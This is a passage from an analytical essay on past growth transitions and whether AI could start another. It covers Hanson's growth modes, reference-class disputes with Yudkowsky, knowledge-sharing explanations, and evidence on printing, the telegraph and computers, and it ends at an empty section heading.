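Records from particular places suggest that growth in the farming era did not have one steady rate. Garfinkel's archaeological series, which use radiocarbon dates to track population, often show isolated bursts of rapid growth. One reader objected that Garfinkel could describe each series with two steady rates, but that the rates differed every time, as did the events that separated them, such as a new technology in one place and a change of climate in another. The reader took this as a sign of random variation around a smoothly rising trend, and also did not trust radiocarbon dates to measure population. Either way, the 900-year doubling time is an average over many local histories, and no simple model of a "farming mode" describes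 them all.

The transitions were also spread out over time. People began to settle and farm about 10,000 years ago, but in Hanson's fits the farming economy only overtakes hunting between 4900 and 4700 BC, about three thousand years later. The world's growth rate rose in the meantime because farming peoples were multiplying faster than everyone else and becoming a larger share of the world's population. Counting this as one event depends on a choice about how to add up regions. If growth instead accelerated smoothly throughout, there were no separate transitions, and Hanson has no sample to forecast from.

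### Balls from one barrel

In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky compares predicting when a student will finish homework to drawing one more ball from a barrel that has already produced many similar balls. The forecast is safe if there have been many draws and the new case differs from the old ones no more than they differ from each other.

Hanson's list fails the first condition, since three or four cases are too few to show much about the population they come from. It does better on the second than it seems to, because his cases already differ so much from each other that AI need not be an outlier. A data centre is arguably more like a factory than a factory is like the evolution of brains. If growth repeatedly sped up by a factor of around 150 in processes this different, that would be strong evidence that the size of a speed-up doesn't depend much on its cause. But the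 speed-ups are that similar only in the CES fit, and only if the evolution of brains is included.

A mixed class also invites what Yudkowsky calls reference class tennis. A LessWrong user named taw put AI forecasts in the class of beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil, and claimed that such beliefs had a success rate of zero. If Yudkowsky had to choose a class, he would choose changes in what does the designing, with the origin of life and the arrival of human designers in a world shaped by evolution as its two earlier members. He would conclude from that class that people who expect things to go on roughly as before end up looking "pathetically overconservative". These two classes and Hanson's lead to three incompatible forecasts, and each class can be described in a way that sounds respectable.

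People who agree on which past cases to use can still reach different forecasts. In the comments, Hanson said that the obvious outside view of contact with aliens is previous examples of contact. Yudkowsky asked why the forecaster shouldn't extrapolate the trend of contacts becoming more peaceful as technology advances, and predict extremely peaceful aliens. The first method uses the cases' average and the second their trend. Yudkowsky suspected that people in such disputes usually pick the reference class that supports what they already believe. He proposed listing the underlying events without a shared label such as "singularity", then asking how much we can learn about AI from them. He thought the inference from agriculture to self-improving AI looks weak when stated this way.

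Hanson replied that we should compare how reliable different abstractions have been in the past, including Yudkowsky's "intelligence" and "self-improving". That is a fair standard, but it doesn't support forecasting from the class of growth transitions, which has no record of successful forecasts either.

### Why the past cases still count for something

Hanson's main defence is that past transitions are among the few concrete guides to what another would look like. In IEEE Spectrum he grants that only fools would confidently expect every pattern to continue, but finds it "pretty foolish to ignore the patterns we see". Roodman defends the outside view as a correction for overconfidence. Both are good reasons not to discard the historical record, but neither makes it more precise, and Roodman's correction should also apply to Hanson's overconfidence.

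Some long-run forecasts are too confident that explosive growth won't happen. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) examines how economists forecast world output to 2100, including two statistical models in which growth per person varies around a constant long-run average. These models forecast growth of about 2 percent a year with a standard deviation of about 1 percent, which puts explosive growth more than 25 standard deviations from the average. They effectively rule it out by construction, because they assume a constant average and use only data since 1900. In a survey of experts, nobody seems to have given explosive growth as much as a 10 percent chance, but the organisers had shown them growth rates only for 1900 to 2000.

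Davidson's alternative, which he calls the ignorance story, starts from distrust of every existing explanation. On this view, nobody knows why growth sped up so much over ten thousand years, so nobody can be sure that it won't speed up again. The steady growth of income per person in the richest countries over the past 150 years is also unexplained, so it's unclear how long it will last. Davidson therefore gives some weight to continued steady growth, some to explosive growth and some to outcomes that fit neither.

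He applies this to the natural objection that no country has ever grown at anything like 30 percent a year. In 5000 BC, the same reasoning would have wrongly ruled out growth of 0.3 percent, because growth had never exceeded 0.03 percent. In 1750, it would have wrongly ruled out 3 percent. He also argues that people who accept that growth rose in steps, but expect no more of them, need to explain why the steps stopped. Being unable to imagine another step isn't enough, since people in 1600 may not have been able to imagine industry.

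Unlike Hanson, Davidson does not forecast a growth rate from past breaks in the growth trend. He thinks that the breaks may follow no pattern, and that if they do, nobody is likely to find it from so few examples. He also puts more weight on a theory of why growth accelerated than on the ignorance story.

An argument from ignorance is weak because it applies equally well at almost any date. A farmer in 1000 BC who knew about the earlier speed-up could have argued that another was possible, but the next one was more than 2,500 years away. The *Superintelligence Reading Group*, a series of LessWrong posts from 2014 about Nick Bostrom's book, points out that history contains only two transitions but a great many occasions when none happened. A good explanation has to account for those occasions too, and they help in estimating how likely another transition is.

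The estimated chance of another transition depends on how one counts the occasions for one. There have been two transitions in the hundred centuries since farming began, or 2 percent per century. Counting from the start of the hunting era, two million years ago, gives 0.01 percent. Hanson instead counts doublings of output. There have been about 26 across the three eras, or one transition for every 13 doublings. At that rate, if the economy doubles five more times this century, the chance of another transition is about one in three. (These figures are also this reference's own arithmetic.) Counting in doublings makes sense if new growth modes depend on the size of the economy, and counting in centuries if they depend on slow processes unaffected by its size. The record of two transitions can't show which is right.

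Steady growth has ended in a large acceleration before, so a forecaster who knew nothing about AI should put the chance of another this century at at least a few percent, well above the near-zero chance in standard economic forecasts. To justify a much higher probability, or to predict how fast the economy would grow afterwards, the forecaster needs a theory of what caused the earlier accelerations.

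## New ways of accumulating and sharing knowledge as the common cause

Hanson also has a theory, separate from his extrapolation, that each acceleration began with a better way to build up and spread useful knowledge. If he is right and AI is another such way, that is a better reason to group AI with farming and industry than the shape of a growth curve.

Hanson calls these changes meta-innovations, innovations that change how fast other innovations accumulate. In *Meta Is Max*, a June 2008 post on Overcoming Bias, he argued that most progress comes from a vast number of small improvements, so even an invention as large as the computer barely affects world economic growth. The only exceptions he could find were the changes behind his growth modes. He wrote that the first farmers were "just better at getting better faster" than the people before them, and not much better at getting food.

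By October 2022 he had made the claim more specific. In *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?* on Overcoming Bias, he says that all the great accelerations seem to come from better ways to spread innovations rather than to create them. His list now begins with natural selection, in which reproduction spreads useful changes, and continues with culture, farming and industry. He is most confident about the oldest cases and least confident about farming and industry, the two that people cite as precedents for AI. He calls his account of farming only plausible and his account of industry a bet.

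### What changed each time

For the first humans, the proposed change is cultural inheritance. People copy what others have learned, add to it and pass it on, whereas a trick that a clever animal works out usually dies with it. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that this explains human success better than individual intelligence does. Despite their large brains, explorers have starved in places where local people lived well, because they did not know what to eat there or how to prepare it. In slides for a lecture, Henrich (2016) attributes human success to accurate copying and sociability, and adds that larger and better-connected populations make more complex tools. Clarke and Heyes (2016), in *The swashbuckling anthropologist*, a review of Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*, are sympathetic to this general view.

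In *What Makes Us Smart* (2023), Henrich and Muthukrishna extend the argument from knowledge to thinking. Communities divide mental work among their members, and institutions such as courts and science help them reach better judgments than a crowd would. Hanson, who draws on the same literature, told the research group AI Impacts that culture and language seem to have come from several modest improvements to the brain rather than from a new kind of brain (*Conversation with Robin Hanson*, 2019). On this view, those improvements carried our ancestors past a threshold, after which knowledge could accumulate from one generation to the next.

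Hanson has given two explanations of farming. In a 2008 post that he and Yudkowsky reprinted, he suggested that people slowly accumulated skill in managing plants and animals until they knew enough to live off the land around one place instead of wandering. In 2022 he proposed that farming made populations denser and more settled, which joined scattered groups into one network of long-distance travel, trade and conquest, so that innovations could spread across the whole network.

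Since at least 2000, Hanson has attributed the rise of industry to networks of specialists, in which experts in the same subject began to tell each other what they had found. He rejects the view that scientific thinking was the key, because it had appeared in many times and places without having much effect. According to the notes in *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson, April 20, 2016* (2016), he told the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) that new systems of communication between experts, such as scientific societies, were the main cause of the Industrial Revolution, more than any invention such as the steam engine.

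His example of how such a network speeds up progress comes from farming. For most of history, a better variety of wheat spread from neighbour to neighbour as people traded the seed. In *A History Of Foom* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson describes farmers who acted like amateur scientists, running many small trials and sharing the results through journals and meetings with others who grew similar crops in similar conditions. A useful result could then reach the farms it suited without passing through farms where it would not have worked. Machines spread even faster, since they depend less on local soil and weather. A manufacturer can also build an improvement into the machine, so its users don't have to learn anything.

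The economic historian Joel Mokyr gives a more detailed account of the same transition. *The Gifts of Athena* (2002) distinguishes knowing how to do something from knowing why it works. In the early nineteenth century, the French confectioner Nicolas Appert preserved food by heating it in sealed jars. Nobody knew why this worked until Louis Pasteur's research on microbes half a century later, so until then people could improve the method only by trial and error. Mokyr argues that earlier bursts of invention ran out because so few techniques rested on any understanding of why they worked. From the eighteenth century, advances in each kind of knowledge increasingly led to advances in the other. He also stresses that encyclopaedias, journals and societies made it easier to find out what other people already knew.

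Hanson's own evidence for the specialist networks is a match between two growth rates. He reasoned that if a new growth mode starts small inside the old economy, something should have been growing at the new rate before the whole economy did. He found that the number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when the world economy took about a century to double. Fifteen years is also the doubling time of the industrial economy in one of his two fits. He thought this supported the idea "only weakly". Related measures grew at other rates: important discoveries doubled every 20 years and the number of American engineers every 10, so there were several chances to find a match.

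### Better knowledge in the idea production function

In the idea production function, dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^φ, a larger population raises only R, the amount of research effort. A better way of accumulating or sharing knowledge lets the same number of people improve technology faster, and it can do so through δ, λ or φ.

- It raises δ if people make more useful improvements at any given level of technology, for example because a discovery in one place now reaches others.
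- It raises λ if people working at the same time duplicate each other less, as when an inventor reads in a journal that someone has already tried his idea.
- It raises φ if past discoveries help more with the next one. Mokyr's knowing why fits here, since a chemist who understands a reaction can use it in places where a memorised recipe would be useless.

Hanson's emphasis on spreading knowledge mostly concerns δ. For example, fifty isolated valleys might each make one useful improvement per century. Once travellers carry ideas between them, each valley can gain up to fifty improvements a century, or fewer if several valleys come up with the same one. Progress is then much faster with the same number of people. This gain can happen only once, because no more valleys can be added after all fifty are connected.

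The same arithmetic gives a rough check on Hanson's second account of farming. To speed up progress 250-fold, a network would have to join at least 250 equal groups that had been inventing separately. About 4 million people were alive when farming began, so each group could have had at most 16,000 people, which is not an absurd size. Still, no trade network linked the Americas to Europe and Asia, so the network Hanson describes can't have covered the whole world.

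A rise in δ affects growth very differently from a rise in φ. Suppose that a constant number of researchers improves technology by 1 percent a year, that φ is zero, and that today's technology counts as 1. The table gives the growth rate of technology after various changes.

| Change today | At once | After 50 years | After 100 years | After 150 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.67% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
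| δ doubles | 2% | 1% | 0.67% | 0.5% |
| φ rises to 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| φ rises to 1.5 | 1% | 1.3% | 2% | 4% |

Doubling δ has a large effect at first, but it wears off. Raising φ has no effect at first and matters more and more later. (With φ at 1.5, growth becomes infinite after 200 years, so the equation can't hold for that long.)

The pattern is similar if the number of researchers grows. Suppose it grows by 1 percent a year and λ is one, so technology also grows by 1 percent. Doubling δ lifts growth to 2 percent, but growth then falls back toward 1 percent, leaving technology twice as advanced as it would have been. Raising φ from zero to a half gradually lifts growth to 2 percent and keeps it there. Raising λ also lifts growth for as long as the number of researchers keeps growing, but λ can't exceed one if doubling the number of researchers at most doubles progress.

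Hanson's growth modes each last for many doublings, so explaining them requires a change with a lasting effect. A higher φ would work, but the increase would have to be large. With λ at 1 and β starting at 3, as in the earlier example of two countries, β would have to fall to 0.05 to make growth sixty times as fast, which means raising φ from −2 to 0.95.

Until about 1880, higher output still led to more people, according to Open Philanthropy, and so to a larger R. A rise in δ could therefore also have had a lasting effect. If the extra people exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, technology grows at a steady rate proportional to δ, so doubling δ permanently doubles growth. A better way to spread knowledge could thus have produced a new growth mode when farming began. For that to happen today, something other than the population would have to grow with output and do the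 research.

### What AI would change

Hanson suggests that the next meta-innovation might be a new kind of language, direct transfer of brain states, better economic incentives to spread innovations, or new forms of social organisation. He does not list AI, and he says he doesn't know what the next one will be. He is confident only that innovations could spread far faster than they do now.

The best reason to add AI to the list is that people can copy it. A hospital that needs a second surgeon has to wait years for someone to train, however skilled its first surgeon is, but a firm that has trained an AI system for a job can run a second copy as soon as it has another computer. In the comments on Overcoming Bias, Gunnar Zarncke describes lossless copying of knowledge as the next step in a series that runs from genes to culture, to lasting artefacts and institutions, and to systematic science.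 He writes that data is already easy to copy, but each new human has to learn from birth how to apply it.

However, a copy that does the same work as the original is just one more worker. If it does research, it raises R, as a larger population would. It raises δ only if copying moves a new skill to places that lacked it. Another commenter argued that copying does this, because a firm could fill a second factory with exact copies of the workers in the first, but was asked how two factories that each find a different improvement would spread both. Copying the workers from one factory discards what the workers in the other have learned. People combine what they have learned by talking to each other, and AI systems would need their own way to do this across separate copies.

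Hanson has a similar doubt about his own favourite scenario, in which engineers build working software copies of particular human brains. He still finds it plausible that these emulations would make the economy double in weeks or months. But his main reason for predicting such fast growth was not that emulations would spread innovations better, so he now regards the scenario as a substantial departure from the earlier transitions.

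An AI system that searches by generating and testing thousands of candidate designs does more research, which again raises R. It could also raise λ if one system keeps track of what all the others have tried. It could raise φ too. Outside the Beltway's *A Bullish View of AI That's Not So Bullish* mentions that human researchers must master ever more material, which is one reason new ideas may be getting harder to find. A system that can absorb a whole scientific literature and pass that learning on to every copy would remove this obstacle, but not another one, which is that researchers have already made the easiest discoveries. How much φ could rise therefore depends on how much of the difficulty comes from having to learn existing knowledge, and the estimated ratio of λ to β doesn't separate the two obstacles.

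AI could also let people apply new knowledge without learning it, much as Hanson says machines do. If the best techniques improve by 1 percent a year and take twenty years to reach the average firm, that firm is about 18 percent less productive than the best firms. If AI systems eliminated the delay, the average firm's productivity would rise once by about 22 percent and then grow by 1 percent a year as before.

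Faster spreading has a much larger effect if each round of improvement has to wait for the last one to spread. If each round adds 10 percent, technology grows by about half a percent a year when a round takes twenty years, and by 10 percent a year when a round takes one year, for as long as each round still adds that much. This is probably the strongest argument for treating AI as another meta-innovation, because faster spreading would then raise the growth rate and not just the level of technology. The argument requires that progress be limited by the delay in spreading ideas rather than the difficulty of having them.

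The history of computers makes it hard to believe that AI would accelerate growth through new ways of sharing knowledge. Hanson told Open Philanthropy that a large enough community of AIs, able to diversify and communicate, might advance through something like cultural evolution, but he then pointed out that computers had long been able to share knowledge easily. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) repeats an observation by Jones that a desktop machine now has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s. Computing power therefore doubled about every two years, yet American growth stayed near 2 percent a year. Hanson's method is to look for something that already grows at the new rate. By that standard, computing was a much better candidate than scientific journals, but no new growth mode followed.

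Zarncke's distinction could answer this objection. Computers shared data and programs, but people still had to learn what to do with them, so human learning remained the bottleneck. AI would be different if it can apply knowledge as well as store it. This reply is reasonable, but it changes the argument. The gain now comes from no longer needing a person for the work, so AI relieves a shortage of labour, as in Hanson's 2008 argument for machine intelligence.

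*Closer to Language than Steam* (2025), a working paper that compares AI to written language, has a similar tension. Fang, Tao and Li argue that the steam engine amplified muscle, whereas writing extended human memory and let people build on recorded knowledge, and that AI likewise extends thought. They model cognitive productivity as the product of human mental capacity, accessible knowledge and effort, each raised to a power. But in this model, writing and printing increase accessible knowledge, while AI multiplies capacity and effort.

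In this model AI, unlike writing, has the same effect as more or abler people working harder, which is a rise in R in the idea production function. The model also has no growth rate, so if the three exponents are each one third and AI multiplies both capacity and effort by ten, productivity rises about 4.6-fold and stays there. Fang and colleagues describe well why AI affects so many kinds of work, but their equations don't connect AI to earlier accelerations of growth.

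### Whether the thesis could be wrong

Every technology embodies some knowledge, so any technological change can be described as a change in knowledge. One reader of Overcoming Bias could see how life and culture had sped up the spread of innovations, but thought that farming and industry were simply innovations in energy production. A defender of the knowledge thesis could answer that coal mining depends on knowing where coal lies and how to pump out the water, but that reasoning would make the thesis true of every transition by definition, and nothing about AI would follow from it.

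A stricter version counts a change only if it helps people improve things unrelated to it. A new crop such as the potato feeds more people but doesn't help a weaver design a better loom, whereas a scientific society can help both farmers and weavers. Natural selection and culture easily pass this test, and so do specialist networks, if Hanson and Mokyr are right about what those networks did.

Farming fits the thesis less well. On Hanson's 2008 account, people kept learning about plants and animals in the old way until they knew enough to settle down. His 2022 account does include a new way of spreading knowledge, but the network that spread it was a result of people settling and living more densely. The explanation for farming, one of the thesis's two best-measured cases, changed completely while the thesis stayed the same, which suggests that the historical record does little to constrain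 the thesis.

The list of cases also has to include failures. Hanson notes that sex, language, writing, and electronic computing and communication all look like large meta-innovations but did not change the growth rate when they appeared. He suggests that they were necessary but not sufficient. Even if he is right, someone who knew only that the handling of knowledge had greatly improved would have had poor grounds for predicting a growth transition.

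It is also unclear whether knowledge changed first. In a 2008 reply to Hanson, Yudkowsky described farming as coming from ordinary human planning and language. Some areas could then support a hundred times as many people, though they were worse fed, and surplus crops later sustained governments, cities and specialists. In this account, farming's direct contribution to progress was a larger R, and better ways of handling knowledge came afterwards.

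Hanson himself wrote that networks of specialists weren't possible until the economy reached a critical scale and density. The networks might still determine how much faster growth becomes, even if density determines when they form. The journals give this reading some support, because they were already multiplying much faster than the economy in 1750, so they can't have been merely a by-product of industrial growth.

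But the growth in journals could also be explained by more people doing research, without anyone getting better at handling knowledge. If research effort used to grow as slowly as farming populations and then began to double every 15 years, as the journals did, technology would eventually grow sixty times as fast, even with δ, λ and φ unchanged. Research effort could keep growing at that rate for a couple of centuries, but not indefinitely, since researchers can't outnumber the population.

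Growth before industry may not have depended much on innovation. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* concludes that models driven by ideas probably overstate the role of innovation. Garfinkel bases this conclusion on what he calls shallow reading in the history of agriculture. If farming populations grew largely because people cleared more land and used existing methods, the growth rate of the farming era is weak evidence of how they learned.

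Some evidence could separate these explanations. Henrich's claim that larger, better-connected populations make more complex tools combines a rise in R with a rise in δ, so a more informative test would compare groups of the same size with different amounts of contact. For industry, the thesis predicts faster improvement in trades that used little coal or steam, as long as their practitioners had joined the new networks. It would count against the thesis if only trades with cheap energy improved, or if regions with equally good networks and equally dense populations did not accelerate.

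AI's effect can be judged by comparing the growth of technology with the amount of research effort, counting both human and AI researchers. AI would have acted like a larger population if research effort rose tenfold and technology at first improved ten times as fast, then slowed as ideas got harder to find. If technology instead improved faster than the added effort could explain, and continued to do so as the easy discoveries ran out, AI would have changed how knowledge accumulates, as Hanson thinks culture and specialist networks did.

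## Writing, printing, the telegraph and computers: better handling of information without a lasting rise in growth

Writing, printing, the telegraph and computers all made knowledge much easier to store or move, but no growth transition followed directly from any of them. Anyone who thinks that better handling of knowledge causes growth transitions has to explain why these did not. Hanson wrote in IEEE Spectrum that the innovations behind farming and industry must have been "far more potent" than fire, writing, computers or plastics. He inferred this from the growth record, without knowing what those innovations were. He also cited the economic historian Angus Maddison's figures for 1950 to 2003, in which the world economy grew fairly steadily and no single technology had much visible effect on growth.

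A steady world total can hide large effects in particular places, though, and economists have measured some of them.

### Writing came after farming

Writing came too late to have caused the farming transition. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) dates the invention of writing to about 3200 BC, nearly five thousand years after people began to farm and some 1,500 years after farming overtook hunting in Hanson's fits. Farming may well have caused writing. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky suggests that farmers, who stayed in one place and repeated the same work, began to trade repeatedly, which led to debt records and then to writing.

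Writing made information easier to keep. A lender could hold a hundred borrowers to exact sums without having to remember the debts. Makrehchi lists administration, contracts and science among the other things writing made possible, but adds that it took centuries to spread.

Yudkowsky attributes much of the faster pace of history after agriculture to writing and professional specialists, both of which he traces to farming. The growth record is too poor to test this. If writing had permanently doubled the farming era's growth rate, the world economy would have been about ten times larger after three thousand years than otherwise. An effect that large should be detectable, but only with a good estimate of world population around 3200 BC, and Garfinkel gave good reason to distrust the estimates for that period. A smaller boost, or one confined to the few places that had scribes, would not show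 up in the record.

### Printing and the growth of cities

Johannes Gutenberg set up the first press in Mainz around 1450. By 1500 about 200 European cities had presses, and the price of books had fallen by two-thirds. Yet economists have not detected any effect of printing on national productivity or income per person. Gregory Clark, an economic historian, concluded that the effect was too small to measure, partly because books were such a small part of the economy.

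Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, looked for the effect of printing in individual cities. He measured growth by population because there are no figures for the cities' income per person. Deaths outnumbered births in towns then, so a town could grow only by attracting migrants, which usually meant its trade was doing well. Between 1500 and 1600, cities with early presses grew 20 percentage points more than cities without them, though the first group had shown no clear advantage in the century before. The gap stayed about the same when he allowed for each city's size, institutions, university, and access to the sea or a river.

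Printers might still have chosen cities that were about to boom. To rule this out, Dittmar used each city's distance from Mainz. At first only a few men in Mainz knew how to print, and the craft spread from there, so nearby cities were more likely to get an early press. As far as he could tell, they had no other advantage. This method gives a much larger effect, 78 percentage points. He found no significant effect when he used distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice or Wittenberg instead. But the standard error of the Mainz estimate implies a 95 percent range from about 1 point to more than 200, so the study is better evidence that printing helped cities than of how much it helped them.

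Most of the benefit of printing went to ports. Printers produced hundreds of manuals that taught merchants arithmetic, bookkeeping and commercial law, and these skills were especially valuable in long-distance trade. The benefit also stayed local, because books were heavy and easily ruined by damp. Carrying them about 360 kilometres added a fifth to their price.

The advantage grew more slowly over time. After the same adjustments for other differences, Dittmar estimates it at 19 points after one century, 26 after two and 30 after three. The extra growth therefore fell from about 0.2 percent a year in the first century to about 0.04 percent in the third, though the sample of cities changes somewhat between periods. A one-off rise in δ, the productivity of research, would produce a similar pattern.

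Even a large effect on these cities would be too small to see in world growth figures. The 135 printing cities in the comparison for 1500 to 1600 had about 3.2 million inhabitants in 1500. An increase of 20 percent is about 600,000 people in a world of several hundred million, and many of them had moved from elsewhere.

### The telegraph and the price of cotton

Before July 1866, news took about ten days to cross the Atlantic by steamship. The first lasting telegraph cable cut this to about one day. This mattered a great deal to merchants who bought cotton in New York and shipped it to Liverpool, because they had to guess what English mills would pay when it arrived.

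Steinwender (2018), in *Real Effects of Information Frictions*, collected daily prices, shipments and news reports from newspapers on both sides of the Atlantic for the year before the transatlantic telegraph cable opened and the year after. Four earlier attempts to lay a cable had failed, so merchants could not have planned around the opening date. After the cable opened, the average gap between cotton prices in New York and Liverpool fell by 35 percent and the variance of the gap fell by 93 percent. Average daily cotton exports from New York to Liverpool rose by more than a third.

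The American Civil War had ended only three months before the data begin, which could have distorted a simple comparison of the two years. But the variance of the price gap also rose when bad weather delayed the mail ships before 1866, and when the cable broke down afterwards. This makes it fairly clear that the speed of news was responsible.

Steinwender estimates that the telegraph was worth 8 percent of the annual value of American cotton exports. About three-quarters of this gain came from shipping cotton at better times, and the rest from more trade on average. Cotton made up a little over half of American exports. If exports were a tenth of American output, a figure chosen only for illustration, the gain would be about 0.4 percent of output. The gain would recur every year, but output would grow no faster after the first increase.

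The improvement also could not be repeated, because once news took only a day, a faster cable could save at most that day, and the cotton still had to travel by ship. The estimate leaves out some longer-term benefits, such as fuller ships and the growth of futures trading, so the total gain was probably larger.

### Computers in the growth accounts

Between 1974 and 1996, the price of memory chips of a given performance fell by a factor of about 27,000, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *U.S. Economic Growth in the Information Age*. Computers spread quickly in these years, but productivity growth was disappointing. The economic historian Paul David (1989) discussed this "productivity paradox" and noted that growth in industrial countries had slowed since the mid-1970s by more than slower growth in labour and capital could explain.

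Economists estimate how much computers contribute by growth accounting, which splits the growth of output per hour of work into parts:

growth of output per hour = sum over all types of capital of (income share × growth of that capital per hour) + improvement in workers' skills + growth of multifactor productivity

An input's income share is the part of total income that its owners receive. Multifactor productivity is the growth that remains after counting all the inputs. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2013), in *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?*, applied this method to American businesses outside farming from 1974 to 2012. They counted the gains both from using information technology (IT) and from making it more efficiently.

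They found that IT's contribution to growth in output per hour rose sharply between 1995 and 2004, then fell back to 0.64 percentage points a year, slightly below its level before 1995. That was still more than a third of the growth after 2004, when output per hour rose by a little over 1.5 percent a year, but the faster growth had lasted less than a decade.

David Byrne and Carol Corrado estimated a larger contribution from IT, 1.4 points a year between 2004 and 2014, according to a summary by the technology policy think tank ITIF (2016). The large gap between estimates for nearly the same years shows how uncertain these figures are. Prices may explain some of the gap, since Byrne and colleagues suspected that official statistics had missed much of the recent fall in chip prices. Growth accounting also assumes that owners receive the full value of what their computers add. If one firm's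 computers help other firms for free, the gain appears in multifactor productivity, where nobody can trace it to computers.

Even during the boom, the gains were concentrated. Robert Gordon argued in *Does the 'New Economy' Measure up to the Great Inventions* (2000) that the trend in multifactor productivity had not accelerated in the 88 percent of the American economy outside durable manufacturing. Jorgenson (2015) found in *The Impact of Information Technology on Postwar US Economic Growth* that a disproportionate share of postwar productivity gains came from industries that produce IT. On this evidence, computers raised productivity most in the industries that make them, so they fit the stricter version of the knowledge thesis poorly.

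### A shortage of information

One explanation for these modest results is that most of the economy was not short of information. Cotton merchants gained a lot from faster news, but few other businesses depended so much on knowing what had happened in Liverpool the day before.

Computers fit this explanation well. Although prices collapsed, the industries that produce IT never reached 7 percent of American business output, according to Byrne and colleagues, and the share of income going to IT capital stayed small. If computing could easily have replaced other inputs, firms should have switched to it so heavily that this share became large. This suggests computing was a poor substitute for other inputs.

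Printing is harder to explain this way, because port cities apparently did gain from cheaper commercial knowledge. But Dittmar thinks print probably did less to spread industrial techniques, which mostly travelled with skilled workers. Practical skill remained scarce even as printed information became cheap. The earliest known published account of how to make movable type, for example, appeared in 1540, ninety years after Gutenberg's press.

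If this is right, AI that only finds, summarises and passes on information would probably affect growth about as much as these technologies did. AI that supplies skill would relieve a different shortage. If written information wasn't scarce, Hanson also needs to show what the networks of specialists in his account of industry provided that books did not.

### Dynamos and delayed gains

The gains from information technology may be real but slow to arrive. David (1990) made this argument about computers by comparing them with electric power. Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan introduced the light bulb in 1879, and Edison's first generating stations opened soon afterwards. Yet electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and took about two more decades to reach half. David pointed out that the light bulb in 1900 was about as old as the microprocessor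 was when he wrote, so his readers could easily be judging computers too early.

Factories were slow to change because they were built around a single steam engine, which turned long shafts that ran through the building. Belts carried power from the shafts to each machine. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with electric power but kept the shafts. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* quotes David's explanation that it didn't pay to scrap plants that still worked. The larger gains came when factories put a separate motor on each machine. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes this change, which took from about 1880 to 1930. It saved energy, but more importantly it let factories produce more with the same labour and capital. Productivity growth in American manufacturing sped up markedly after the First World War.

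David warned against writing computers off five years before the computer boom began in 1995. The boom supported his view, but it ended in 2004. Byrne and colleagues report a comment by the economist Chad Syverson that faster productivity growth from electrification also lasted only about a decade before slowing, although it later picked up again.

A delay changes when the gains arrive but does not make the faster growth permanent. If reorganising every factory raises output by 20 percent and the work takes twenty years, annual growth is about 0.9 percentage points higher during those years, then returns to its earlier rate.

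Delay also explains little about the older technologies. The telegraph affected cotton prices almost immediately, and the press helped cities most in the first full century after its invention. Cheap books may plausibly have produced the readers and writers who made the Industrial Revolution possible about three hundred years later, but printing would then be one condition among several and couldn't explain the timing by itself. Crediting writing in the same way requires a delay of five thousand years, and if delays can be that long, no evidence could count against the theory.

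David's argument shows that small measured gains from AI in its first years would be poor evidence against large gains later, particularly if firms must reorganise to use it well. But judging by electricity and computers, those later gains would amount to a decade or so of somewhat faster growth, far less than a new growth mode.

### Gains hidden in a steady rate

These technologies may also have kept growth from slowing. Suppose that ideas are getting harder to find, with β at 3, and that the number of researchers is fixed. For technology to keep growing at 1 percent a year, research productivity, δ, must rise by 3 percent a year, which means doubling every 23 years. A series of inventions that each doubled research productivity might therefore only hold growth steady, and their effect would not be visible in the growth curve.

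The evidence from computers partly supports this. Subtracting IT's 0.64 points from American productivity growth after 2004 leaves less than 1 percent a year, compared with a long-run average of about 2.25 percent since 1889. ITIF compares Byrne and Corrado's higher estimate, 1.4 points a year, with total productivity growth of only half a point between 2010 and 2015. The two figures cover different periods, but taken literally they suggest that productivity would have fallen without IT. That probably overstates how much the economy depended on IT, since firms that could not buy computers would have spent the money on something else.

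This explanation also requires a coincidence. New technologies had to offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas closely enough to keep growth roughly steady for decades. More researchers could have made up for any shortfall, but then the increase in researchers would partly explain the steady growth.

The idea is almost impossible to test for earlier centuries. Output in the farming era grew by about 8 percent per century on average. If printing had doubled that rate worldwide, output after a hundred years would have been another 8 percent higher, which is much smaller than the likely errors in estimates of early population. The lack of a visible effect is therefore only weak evidence that printing did not raise world growth.

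AI could likewise become important without causing a growth transition. It would then account for a rising share of growth while the overall growth rate stayed the same. Under some forecasts, growth would even slow if IT's contribution faded and AI's replaced it. Acemoglu's estimates, for example, imply that AI will add less than a fifth of what IT added to American productivity growth between 2004 and 2012.

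### Help for thinkers, or more of them

All four technologies left most of the thinking to people. Written records help a lender remember debts, but the lender still has to decide whom to trust. The transatlantic telegraph gave cotton merchants more recent prices after 1866, but they still had to decide how much to ship. In the idea production function, these technologies made R more productive without directly adding to it.

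Computers that speed up only part of a researcher's work can raise her output only up to a limit. Suppose she spends half her time on calculations and looking things up. A computer that does both almost instantly lets her finish about twice as much work. A faster one adds almost nothing, because the other half of her work takes as long as before. This would explain why the enormous rise in computing power that Jones describes did not speed up American growth.

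Printing added some thinkers indirectly. Dittmar mentions Thomas Platter, who wandered across Europe without money and started school at 18. He worked as a rope maker to pay for books, taught himself Greek and Hebrew, and became a professor and printer. Cheap books must have made scholars of many people like him. But each needed years of study, and the size of the population limited how many scholars there could be.

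This is probably the best of the four explanations. It doesn't depend on a coincidence or a long delay, and it applies to technologies as different as clay tablets and microprocessors. It also overlaps with the idea that information was not scarce, if what people lacked was the time and skill to use it. But it makes Hanson's account of industry harder to defend, because scientific societies and journals also helped existing thinkers without creating new ones. He would have to argue that societies and journals changed how knowledge accumulates in a way the printing press did not.

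On this explanation, AI would have a much larger effect than earlier information technologies only if it could do the thinking itself.

### Where a tool becomes a worker

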